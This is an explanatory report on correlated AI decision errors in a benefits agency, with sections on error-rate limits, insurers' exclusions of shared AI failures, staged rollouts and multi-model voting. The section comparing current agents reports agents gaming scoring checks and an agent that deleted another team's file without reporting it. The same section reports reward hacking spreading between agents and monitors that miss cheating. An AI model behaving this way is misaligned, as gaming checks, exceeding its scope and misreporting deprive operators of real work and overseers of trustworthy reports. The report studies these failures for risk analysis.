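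| 100% | 5.3 | 0.019% | 0.0019% | 0.019% |

The multiples are for a million decisions. If the number of decisions grows tenfold and the appeals office stays the same size, the allowed error rate falls tenfold in every row. This is easy to overlook when a provider sells the same model to a growing number of agencies whose claimants all go to the same courts. If the office grows in step with the decisions, the allowed rate rises slightly for independent errors, but not noticeably with a swing of 50% or 100%.

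The agency can tolerate a higher average error rate from a steadier system. Halving the swing from 100% to 50% almost doubles the allowed rate, from 0.019% to 0.036%, which helps the agency about as much as halving the error rate would. The agency therefore needs suppliers to report the swing as well as average accuracy.

The allowed error rate also depends on how often the agency is willing to exceed the limit, especially when the swing is large. If the agency moved from one in 200 years to the British safety regulator's one in 5,000, the allowed rate with independent errors would fall only from 0.092% to 0.089%. With a swing of 50% it would fall to 0.026%, and with a swing of 100% to 0.012%.

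Few agencies know their swing well enough to pick a row. The allowed rate is 0.062% for the agency that estimated a swing of about 20% from five years of counts. But the 95% confidence interval for that swing ran from 13%, where the allowed rate is 0.072%, to 64%, where it is 0.029%. A cautious agency would aim for 0.029%, less than a third of its current error rate, and might later find that a much smaller cut would have been enough.

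Real benefit programmes have much higher error rates than these. A limit of 1,000 failures would be pointless for a programme like SNAP, which has a payment error rate above 10%, but the multiples still apply. If it could handle 100,000 failures among a million decisions and its rate swung by 20%, it could have at most roughly 63,000 failures in an average year.

### Where a lower error rate stops helping

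The table holds the swing fixed, which means that when the average error rate falls, the good and bad years improve in the same proportion. Improvements may not work that way. Suppose the error correlation stays at 0.001 instead. Since ρ is about c²p, the swing then has to grow as the error rate falls:

| Error rate p | Expected failures | Swing, if ρ stays at 0.001 | Worst year, if ρ stays at 0.001 | Worst year, if the swing stays at 100% |
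|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | about 5,300 | about 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 316% | about 2,100 | about 530 |
| 0.0022% | 22 | 670% | about 1,000 | about 120 |

At a fixed correlation, a tenfold cut in the error rate lowers the number of failures in the worst year by only 60%, to about 2,100. That is still twice the agency's limit, even though half of all years would have no failures. To meet the limit, the agency would have to cut its error rate to about 0.0022%, 45 times lower than the starting rate, and about six years in seven would then have no failures.

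Which column is more realistic depends on which errors the improvement removes. If engineers make the model better at everything, including whatever goes wrong in bad years, the swing might stay roughly the same. If they mostly fix the mistakes that turn up in everyday use, they remove scattered errors and leave the rare shared ones, so the bad years stand out more. The correlation ρ need not stay fixed either. It rises if the agency removes only errors that occur at a steady rate, because the variance of the yearly rate stays the same and is divided by a smaller p.

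A common shock is the extreme case. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of a shock that adds 10,000 failures. One year in a hundred would then exceed the limit of 1,000, twice as often as the agency allows. Lowering the ordinary error rate can't change this, because the shock would cause 10,000 failures even if the model made no ordinary mistakes.

The agency can meet its limit only by making the shock rarer or smaller. If the shock's annual probability fell to 0.4%, the limit would leave 0.1% for bad luck in ordinary years. The ordinary error rate could then be as high as 0.091%, almost the same as with no shock. But the limit is weak, because it would still allow a shock that spoils 10,000 claims once every 250 years on average. If ten unrelated faults could each spoil that many claims, each would need an annual probability below about 0.05%.

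Several limits together would be harder to satisfy by accident than a single one. If an event ten times as large must be ten times as rare, the agency could allow more than 1,000 failures once in 200 years, more than 10,000 once in 2,000 years and more than 100,000 once in 20,000 years. The shock with a probability of 0.4% would be eight times as likely as the second limit allows. An agency with a smooth swing of 100% and an average of 188 failures would pass easily, since its one-in-2,000 year has about 1,400 failures.

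The agency cannot practically verify any of these probability limits from its own experience, because it would need 598 clean years to show that it had met even the first.

A limit on the shock's size is easier to check. If the shock keeps its 1% probability, about half of the shock years can be allowed to exceed 1,000 failures, so the ordinary average plus the failures added by the shock must total at most about 1,000. With 900 ordinary failures, the shock can add only about 100, and with 500, it can add about 500. A lower ordinary error rate helps again here because it allows for a larger shock.

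A reach of 500 claims is a demanding target. At about 2,740 claims a day, a fault that made every decision wrong would affect 500 claims in four and a half hours. One that affected 1% of claims would take about 18 days but would be much harder to see. Under the aviation rule, the agency would have to meet such a target for every single fault it could think of, regardless of how likely each one was.

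### How current AI agents compare

Measured failure rates for AI agents are mostly far above the rates in the table, but the available figures don't measure errors in routine decisions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

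*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

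If the agency's per-case error rate were 0.8%, it would expect 8,000 failures a year. That is nearly nine times the expected number that the limit of 1,000 allows with independent errors, and about 42 times the expected number it allows with a swing of 100%.

The score measures cheating rather than wrong decisions, so the true error rate on routine claims could be well below 0.8% or well above it. A model can misjudge a claim without cheating, which the test would not count, or cheat and still reach the right decision. The average also weights the 25 scenarios equally, whereas an agency's claims are mostly of a few common types, and many of them may offer no opportunity to cheat.

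The test is also too small to confirm rates as low as the agency needs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. An agency would need about 3,300 independent test claims with no errors to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.092%, and about 16,000 to show that it is below 0.019%. Even then, it would have tested only one set of conditions.

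Measured rates can also be too low because the tester misses some failures. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full record of each run and look for cheating, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. The institute checked this monitor against examples identified by hand, but it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. An agency that audits claims with another model has the same problem. If the auditor misses half the errors, an agency that measures an error rate of 0.09% and believes it has met its limit actually has a rate of 0.18%.

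An error rate measured on agents working alone may not hold when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

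The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

With these two rates, the average depends heavily on how far cheating has already spread. If a tenth of the agents have a cheating neighbour, about 6% of all agents cheat. If half do, 23% cheat. Contact between agents therefore raises the average rate and also makes their failures correlated, so an agency that tested agents in isolation could underestimate both. Vaid gave the agents tasks with automated checks that they could game, which again differs from deciding claims. But an agency that used teams of agents with shared notes would have to measure their error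 rate under those conditions.

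## How do insurers treat AI errors that could all happen at once?

Insurers cover some AI errors, usually up to $25 million or $50 million per customer, but they are wary of a single model failure that would harm many customers at once. An insurer that misjudges whether errors are independent or correlated can go bankrupt, so insurers' decisions are a practical test of the difference.

### Why pooling works for some losses and not others

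Suppose an insurer covers 100 agencies like the one in the running example and pays $1,000 for each wrong decision. Each agency makes about 900 errors in an ordinary year and 10,900 in a year when the fault occurs, which has a 1% chance of happening. On average, the insurer would pay $1 million per agency each year, or $100 million in total.

If the agencies use different models with unrelated faults, about four of the 100 have a bad year in the insurer's worst year, and it pays about $130 million. If its premiums just cover the average, it needs another $30 million in reserve. With 10,000 such agencies, the worst year would cost only about 3% more than the average. But if all 100 agencies rent the same model and its fault affects them all in the same year, the worst year costs about $1.09 billion, almost eleven times the average, and adding customers doesn't lower that ratio.

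Errors within each agency are equally correlated in both cases. What matters to the insurer is whether its customers have their bad years together.

The insurer with the shared fault would look healthy in 99 years out of 100, collecting $100 million and paying out $90 million each year. Over 99 years those surpluses would add up to $990 million, which is what it would lose in the hundredth. But the bad year could just as easily be the third, when the insurer would have built up only $20 million in surpluses.

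Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) derive a general insurance version of the earlier result that a shared shock does not average out, in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. In their model, a shock affects all customers with probability q. The average claim per customer is μ₀ without the shock and μ₁ with it, and claims are independent given whether the shock happens.

With many customers, the differences between individual claims average out and only the effect of the shock remains. Its variance has the same form as for the agency's ordinary and bad years:

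variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

For the 100 agencies with the shared fault, q is 1%, μ₀ is $0.9 million and μ₁ is $10.9 million. The standard deviation stays at about $1 million per agency, as large as the average payment, no matter how many agencies join.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if an insurer's assets per customer stay clearly below μ₁, its chance of running out of money is at least about q, the probability of the shock, once the pool is large. If q is 1% a year, that chance is twice what the European one-in-200 standard allows, and it grows to about 40% over 50 years. If q were 0.4%, the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against the shock.

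To show the scale, Xu and colleagues suppose that the shock has a 1% probability and costs $50,000 per customer. They give the average yearly costs below, and the cost in a shock year is 100 times as high:

| Customers | Average cost of the shock per year | Cost in a year with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 1 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 10 million | $5 billion | $500 billion |

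These numbers are illustrative, as Xu and colleagues say, because nobody has measured either input. With these numbers, ordinary claims for ten million customers come to $50 billion a year. The shock would add only a tenth to the average annual cost of claims, but in the year it happened it would cost ten times as much as that year's ordinary claims.

### What insurers have excluded

In 2025, several large American insurers began asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. They included AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover just because an accuser alleged that AI was used.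 AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option.

Chubb covers certain isolated AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, according to AgentInsured, a website about AI insurance. The site also reports that Beazley and QBE cap AI-related cyber payments at about 10% of a policy's total limit.

Berkley's wording would exclude all the agency's AI errors, including the 900 in an ordinary year. Under an exclusion like Chubb's, the 900 could be covered, and perhaps also a bad year caused by the agency's own faulty guidance note. But if a fault in a rented model affected all 100 agencies, they would lose their cover in the year they needed it most.

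Aon, an insurance broker, says insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million, according to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure*. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times in November 2025 that they can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

The number of claims can't be the whole problem, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million. The problem is also that each policy limits what one customer can receive, but nothing automatically limits the total across customers. Ten thousand policies with limits of $25 million each would expose insurers to as much as $250 billion.

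By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to reporting cited by CSIS. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such exclusions. Most used standard forms that became available in January from Verisk, which writes policy wording for the industry. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

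Insurers may exclude AI from their policies, but in March 2026 more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither clearly included nor clearly excluded them, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have usually not charged for it. In September, Verisk warned of a new kind of silent exposure, in which insurers might not recognise that a cyber event had caused a loss, according to *AI agents could create an 'invisible cyber' challenge for insurers* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026). They could then also miss that many claims came from the same event.

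In autumn 2026, many insurers can withdraw AI cover but may not have done so. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

Market surveys seem to disagree about how much cover exists. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reproduced by CSIS, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% of combinations were covered and 20% excluded. The 53% is an upper bound because the paper includes specialist AI products and counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing says so.

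They found eight products that cover hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, but none that covers the combined losses of many insured companies when a shared model fails. Of the boundary cases they examined, they consider only these combined losses a truly new problem for insurance.

### Who would pay for a very large shared failure?

According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They probably could not cover the $50 billion shock in the table.

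Trout and colleagues also describe a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. They suggest it could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which published the report and sells insurance for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. One of its founders predicted a $500 billion market for this insurance, according to Fortune (2025). The report has co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, but they don't necessarily endorse all its claims.

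The main precedent for a sudden withdrawal of AI cover is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which led to more than $40 billion in insured losses. Insurers then restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share the risk. This makes a similar withdrawal of AI cover plausible, but it doesn't show whether $100 billion in damage would grow into trillions.

A government can't make the losses independent either, but it can spread them over time, which a private insurer may not survive long enough to do. If the shared fault struck the 100 agencies in the third year, a government could borrow the missing $990 million and recover it from premiums over the following decades. This works only if the government has estimated the probability of the fault correctly. If the true probability were 2%, premiums would fall short by about $10 million a year on average.

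CSIS recommends preparing a public backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the United States. Under that act, each nuclear operator carries some insurance, the whole industry contributes after a large accident, and the federal government is the final backstop. AIUC's report sketches an AI version with a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the $100 billion scenario, the government would have to pay most of the cost. CSIS prefers this model to the US terrorism insurance scheme, which critics say works as a subsidy and encourages carelessness.

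Deciding when the backstop applies would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could cause thousands of small losses in different industries, and someone would have to show that they were one event. Insurers and the drug company Merck argued for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled in 2024.

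Leung and colleagues expect a public backstop to come last among six possible arrangements, after steps such as customers using more than one model provider and companies forming their own insurance pools. Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster happens, but nobody has yet agreed on a measurable AI event that would trigger them.

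### Is correlation the main obstacle?

Some insurers cover the risk of a bad year. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. Suppose the agency bought such a policy with a threshold of 0.12%, or 1,200 errors a year. It would almost never receive a payment if its errors were independent, but it would receive one in about one of every six years if its error rate swung by 20% from year to year.

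This insurance therefore mainly covers errors that are correlated within one customer's system. Munich Re can pool that risk as long as its customers' systems go wrong in different years. It also limits the amount of each guarantee and receives regular reports, which could reveal several systems getting worse at once. Leung and colleagues say these features help Munich Re manage its own exposure but don't solve the problem for the whole market.

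CSIS argues that insurers' most fundamental obstacle is a lack of information. They can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. So they can't tell careful customers from careless ones, and the customers with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy cover. CSIS recommends that independent organisations check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the CSIS report.

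The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop as it did for cyberattacks.

The broadest exclusions suggest that correlation is not the only obstacle to insuring AI errors. If insurers feared only widespread failures, they could exclude those, as Chubb reportedly does, and keep covering isolated errors. Berkley's wording excludes both. Isolated errors can also be hard to price because the amounts at stake vary widely. False statements by AI systems cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and led to a claim of at least $110 million against Google in another.

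Still, insurers sometimes cover a risk without public loss data. Leung and colleagues cite a comparison of insurance products with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it, possibly because drift can go unnoticed.

Better data wouldn't remove the cost of a shared failure. An insurer that knew the probability of the shared fault was exactly 1% would still need $990 million beyond its premiums for the bad year. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, detailed records of what agents did reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. But premiums reliably covered claims only if insurers also added a large charge for the worst losses. The largest charge tested made premiums sufficient in about 80% of simulated portfolios, but it reduced the share of AI deployments worth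 insuring from 100% to about half. The losses were largely invented, so the percentages are not predictions.

Data could still help an insurer avoid taking on too many customers who depend on the same model. Suppose the 100 agencies it insures were split equally among three providers, each with its own unrelated 1% fault. The insurer's payout in its worst year would fall from $1.09 billion to about $420 million. That is still more than three times the $130 million it would pay if every agency used a different model. Spreading the risk much further may be hard, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

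## What lowers the worst-year total when a lower error rate does not?

Insurance changes who pays for a shared fault, but not how many people receive a wrong decision because of it. That number is the product of three factors:

failures added by a shock = decisions per day that the fault can affect × days until someone stops it × added share wrong

The fault with a 1% yearly probability can affect all of the agency's roughly 2,740 daily decisions and makes about 1% more of them wrong. That adds 27 or 28 failures a day, or about 10,000 in a full year. If the agency stops the fault after 30 days, it adds only about 830 failures.

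| Change | Failures the fault adds | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | about 10,900 |
| Everyday errors halved | 10,000 | about 10,500 |
| Added share wrong halved | 5,000 | about 5,900 |
| Fault limited to a tenth of claims | 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| Fault stopped after 30 days | 830 | about 1,700 |
| Last three changes together | 40 | about 980 |

Because the factors multiply, moderate improvements in all three nearly remove the shock from the yearly total. Prevention makes shocks rarer but not smaller.

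### Finding and stopping a fault

Suppose staff recheck a random 1% of claims, about 27 a day, and stop the system if they find two errors in one week. In ordinary conditions they find an error about every 40 days, and the rule causes a false alarm about twice in three years. With the fault, they find about two errors a week and stop the system after 11 days on average, by which time the fault has added about 310 failures. These figures assume that staff check claims on the same day and recognise every error. They won't recognise every error if they misunderstand the law in the same way that the model misapplies it.

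Checking 1% of claims finds one error in every hundred, so the second is found after about 200 errors, whether the fault spoils 1% of claims or all of them. Those 200 errors take about a week to occur if 1% of claims are wrong, but less than two hours if every claim is. In the second case, a reviewer who needs a day to check a claim will be far too late.

Faults that fast need an automatic stop, such as a daily cap on refusals. If the agency normally refuses 20% of claims, it makes about 550 refusals a day, and chance alone would almost never raise that above 650. With a cap of 650, a system that began refusing every claim after a bad update would stop in under six hours, after about 520 wrong refusals instead of about 2,200 by the end of the day. But a fault that adds 27 wrong refusals a day would not trigger the cap, nor would one that wrongly grants claims.

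A cap can also limit the number of decisions made before feedback arrives. If HMRC had kept opening child benefit enquiries at the pace of its first seven weeks until parents had replied, it would have opened about a tenth as many in the next seven weeks as it did.

### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers. The system could also restore the old version automatically. But changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies this as the main thing two outages had in common. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to its bot-detection system caused failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change meant to protect customers from a security flaw took down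 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

An agency could easily have the same gap. It might test a new model version for weeks but let an official edit the guidance for every claim at once, even though a wrong income limit in the guidance can cause as many wrong decisions as a bad model.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that releases settings gradually, watches for problems and undoes the change if it finds any. Programs that can't read new settings now keep the old ones where possible. The company also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the least critical group first. By Cloudflare's own estimate, the faulty November update would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, which seems reasonable for a fault that shows up immediately.

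Suppose the agency tries each update on 1% of claims for a week and on 10% for a second week. The 1% fault would cause about two failures in the first week and 19 in the second, compared with about 385 if the agency had applied the update to every claim for both weeks. The trial would cover only about 2,100 claims, so staff could check them all. The small number of claims in the first week also limits the evidence, leaving a 12% chance that staff would see no errors that week. After two weeks they would expect about 23 errors in total, compared with two from a sound update.

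The agency has to do this checking because a wrong refusal looks just like a correct one, whereas a website that fails to load, as in Cloudflare's case, shows an error page. Staged release also does not protect against faults from outside, such as a change in the claims or an update that a model provider makes without telling its customers.

The tools for stopping a fault can fail along with the system. During both outages, Cloudflare's security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed, and some internal tools depended on services that were down. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill in April 2026. An agency that audits its decisions with the same model that made them has a similar weakness.

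### When the repair causes the failure

Rushing to repair systems can also cause shared failures, as a series of outages in the United States showed in mid-November 2026. Within a few days, the country had its longest nationwide halt to flights since September 2001, five large banks had problems, and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed (Kuo 2026, *Patch Me If You Can*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the bank and NSA outages to badly installed security patches (Forlini 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America's chief executive also blamed urgent patching for the recent glitches (Betz 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

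AI had made it much faster to find security flaws, so companies had far more to fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always fully test every update, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He expects the disruption to ease once companies fix the underlying problems.

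Patches may not explain every outage. Kuo notes that the organisations' own explanations included a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Still, Cloudflare's December outage also began with a hurried defence against a newly found flaw.

The number of rushed fixes matters as well as the quality of each one. Suppose the agency installs one fix a month for all claims at once, and each has a 1% chance of making every decision wrong for a day. The chance of at least one bad fix in a year is about 11%. The chance of two or more is 0.6%, so the worst year includes two and has about 6,400 failures. If the agency first tried each fix on 1% of claims for a day, a bad one would cause only 27 wrong decisions, but the old flaw would still affect the other 99% of claims for that day. That delay is usually worth it for an ordinary mistake, but it may not be for a flaw that attackers are already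 exploiting.

### Dividing the claims among several models

The agency could also split its claims evenly among four models. Suppose each model has a 1% yearly chance of the same kind of fault, independently of the others. A fault then adds about 2,500 failures instead of 10,000, but faults happen about four times as often. The average is still 1,000 failures a year.

| Models | Chance of at least one fault in a year | Failures one fault adds | Worst year |
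|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10,000 | about 10,900 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 5,000 | about 6,000 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2,500 | about 3,500 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1,000 | about 2,000 |

If every fault affects all the models at once, perhaps because they use the same guidance or income data, the worst-year total stays at 10,900 no matter how many models there are.

Even with independent faults, four models aren't obviously better for the agency than one. If its appeals office can handle only 1,000 failures a year, failures will exceed that limit about four times as often. The argument for dividing the claims is that large shocks do disproportionate harm. In the earlier example of an office that could clear 600 extra cases a year, a shock of 10,000 cases caused about 83,000 years of waiting. A shock of 2,500 causes about 5,200, so four of them cause about a quarter as much waiting as the large one.

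Real models would probably fall somewhere between independent and fully shared faults. Let r be the correlation between two models' yearly error rates, and suppose that m models with equally variable rates take equal shares of the claims. The overall error rate is then the average of m rates, and its variance is that of a single model's rate multiplied by:

[1 + (m − 1)r] / m

The numerator is the variance inflation factor again, with models in place of decisions. For four models, the result is 0.25 if r is 0, 0.625 if r is 0.5 and 1 if r is 1. At r = 0.5, using four models reduces the swing in the error rate by only about a fifth, and adding more models could never reduce it by more than 29%. Researchers have found that different models often make the same errors on the same cases, but how often they do so is a different quantity from r.

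The variance alone doesn't show how large the rare shared shocks are. Suppose each model's 1% risk consists of a 0.3% chance of a fault that affects all four models and a 0.7% chance of a fault that affects only that model. Then r is about 0.3, and the worst-year total is about 3,500 failures, the same as with independent faults. But about one year in 330 has about 10,900 failures. The expected shortfall is about 8,100, compared with 3,800 if the faults were independent.

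### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Instead of dividing the claims, the agency could have three models decide every claim and follow the majority. This takes three times as much computing, but a faulty model's error does harm only when at least one of the other two makes the same error. If each of the other two independently makes 10% of the faulty model's 10,000 extra errors, about 1,900 of them still become final decisions.

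Software engineers call the same idea N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently, a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

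Six programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain these faults.

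Voting would still have greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. The figure would have been about one if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not dismiss it as useless.

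Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written separately can fail together. They define an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. The mathematics is the same as for the mixture model, with inputs in place of years, so programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

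In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, while the model that assumes independent failures predicts five. Eckhardt and Lee chose these percentages because they seemed reasonable, not from data.

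Adding voters can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails there with probability 65%, compared with 60% for one program. Similarly, Norwegian officials and courts all misread the same European rules.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

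Using different languages or agents did not prevent programs from failing on exactly the same inputs. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A program with a fault that rare had a 92% chance of passing the 200 screening tests.

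Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, but most of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting removed its errors but did much less to correct the circle mistake. The threefold improvement is also far smaller than the roughly nineteenfold one that the 1986 counts imply, although both experiments used only one programming problem.

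### Do only prevention and less sharing help?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection and repair can't lower the harm from a shock that strikes many AI agents at once. Only prevention or less sharing can. Their formula for the expected shortfall of the harm per agent, when there are very many agents, is:

θφ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p_sys / (1 − τ)

Here θ is the harm from one failure. An agent fails with probability φ₀ without the shock and φ with it, g is the share of agents exposed to the shock, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. As before, p_sys is the probability of the shock and 1 − τ is the share of worst cases in the average. For an agency with a 0.4% yearly chance of a fault that adds 10,000 failures to the usual 900, the formula gives about 8,900.

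Detection doesn't appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that the harm is irreversible and that detection comes too late to affect it. Their conclusion follows from these assumptions. They accept in their preface that detection and reversal work well on reversible harm, but the policy advice in their abstract omits the condition that the harm is irreversible.

Later review cannot reduce harm that is both irreversible and immediate. In one example, an agent has about a 0.6% chance per episode of causing a permanent loss of at least $50,000. Averaged over the worst 1% of episodes, the loss is at least about $30,000, far above the example's limit of $2,500. The sensible response is to deny the agent the power to cause that loss. A benefits agency could likewise let its model decide claims but not start prosecutions.

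Most wrong benefit decisions can be at least partly reversed. If the agency stops the 0.4% fault after 30 days, its expected shortfall drops from about 8,900 to 1,600, even though the fault is just as likely and all claims still share one model. If it then corrects 90% of the 830 extra failures soon enough to prevent lasting damage, about 80 people remain wronged.

Stopping a fault can help even if each error is permanent. The agency can't undo a decision after someone has lost their home because of it, but stopping the fault on day 30 protects everyone whose claim comes later. Nagaraj and Lee's formula leaves out later claims because it assumes the shock reaches all the exposed agents in one episode. That assumption fits thousands of trading agents selling in the same second much better than it fits a year of benefit claims.

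The formula also overstates the benefit of less sharing. Moving half the claims to another model halves g and lowers the expected shortfall to 4,900, but only if the second model never has a shock of its own. If the second model has the same 0.4% risk of a shock, independently of the first, the expected shortfall is nearly 6,000.

Sharing one model also has some advantages once the agency can detect faults. If the claims are divided among four models, a 1% check covers only about seven claims a day from each, so a fault in one takes four times as long to find. Each fault still causes about 200 failures before the check finds a second error, the same as with a single model, but faults are four times as common. Dividing the claims therefore loses much of its benefit for an agency that relies on these checks.

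A shared fault also needs only one repair. If 18 programs contain the same circle mistake, one person can work out the correction and apply it to all of them, whereas different mistakes would each need their own investigation. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault in more than 3,000 cars within two weeks because they all ran the same software. An agency with one model can correct its decisions on all future claims just as quickly, although it should test the repair on 1% of claims first.
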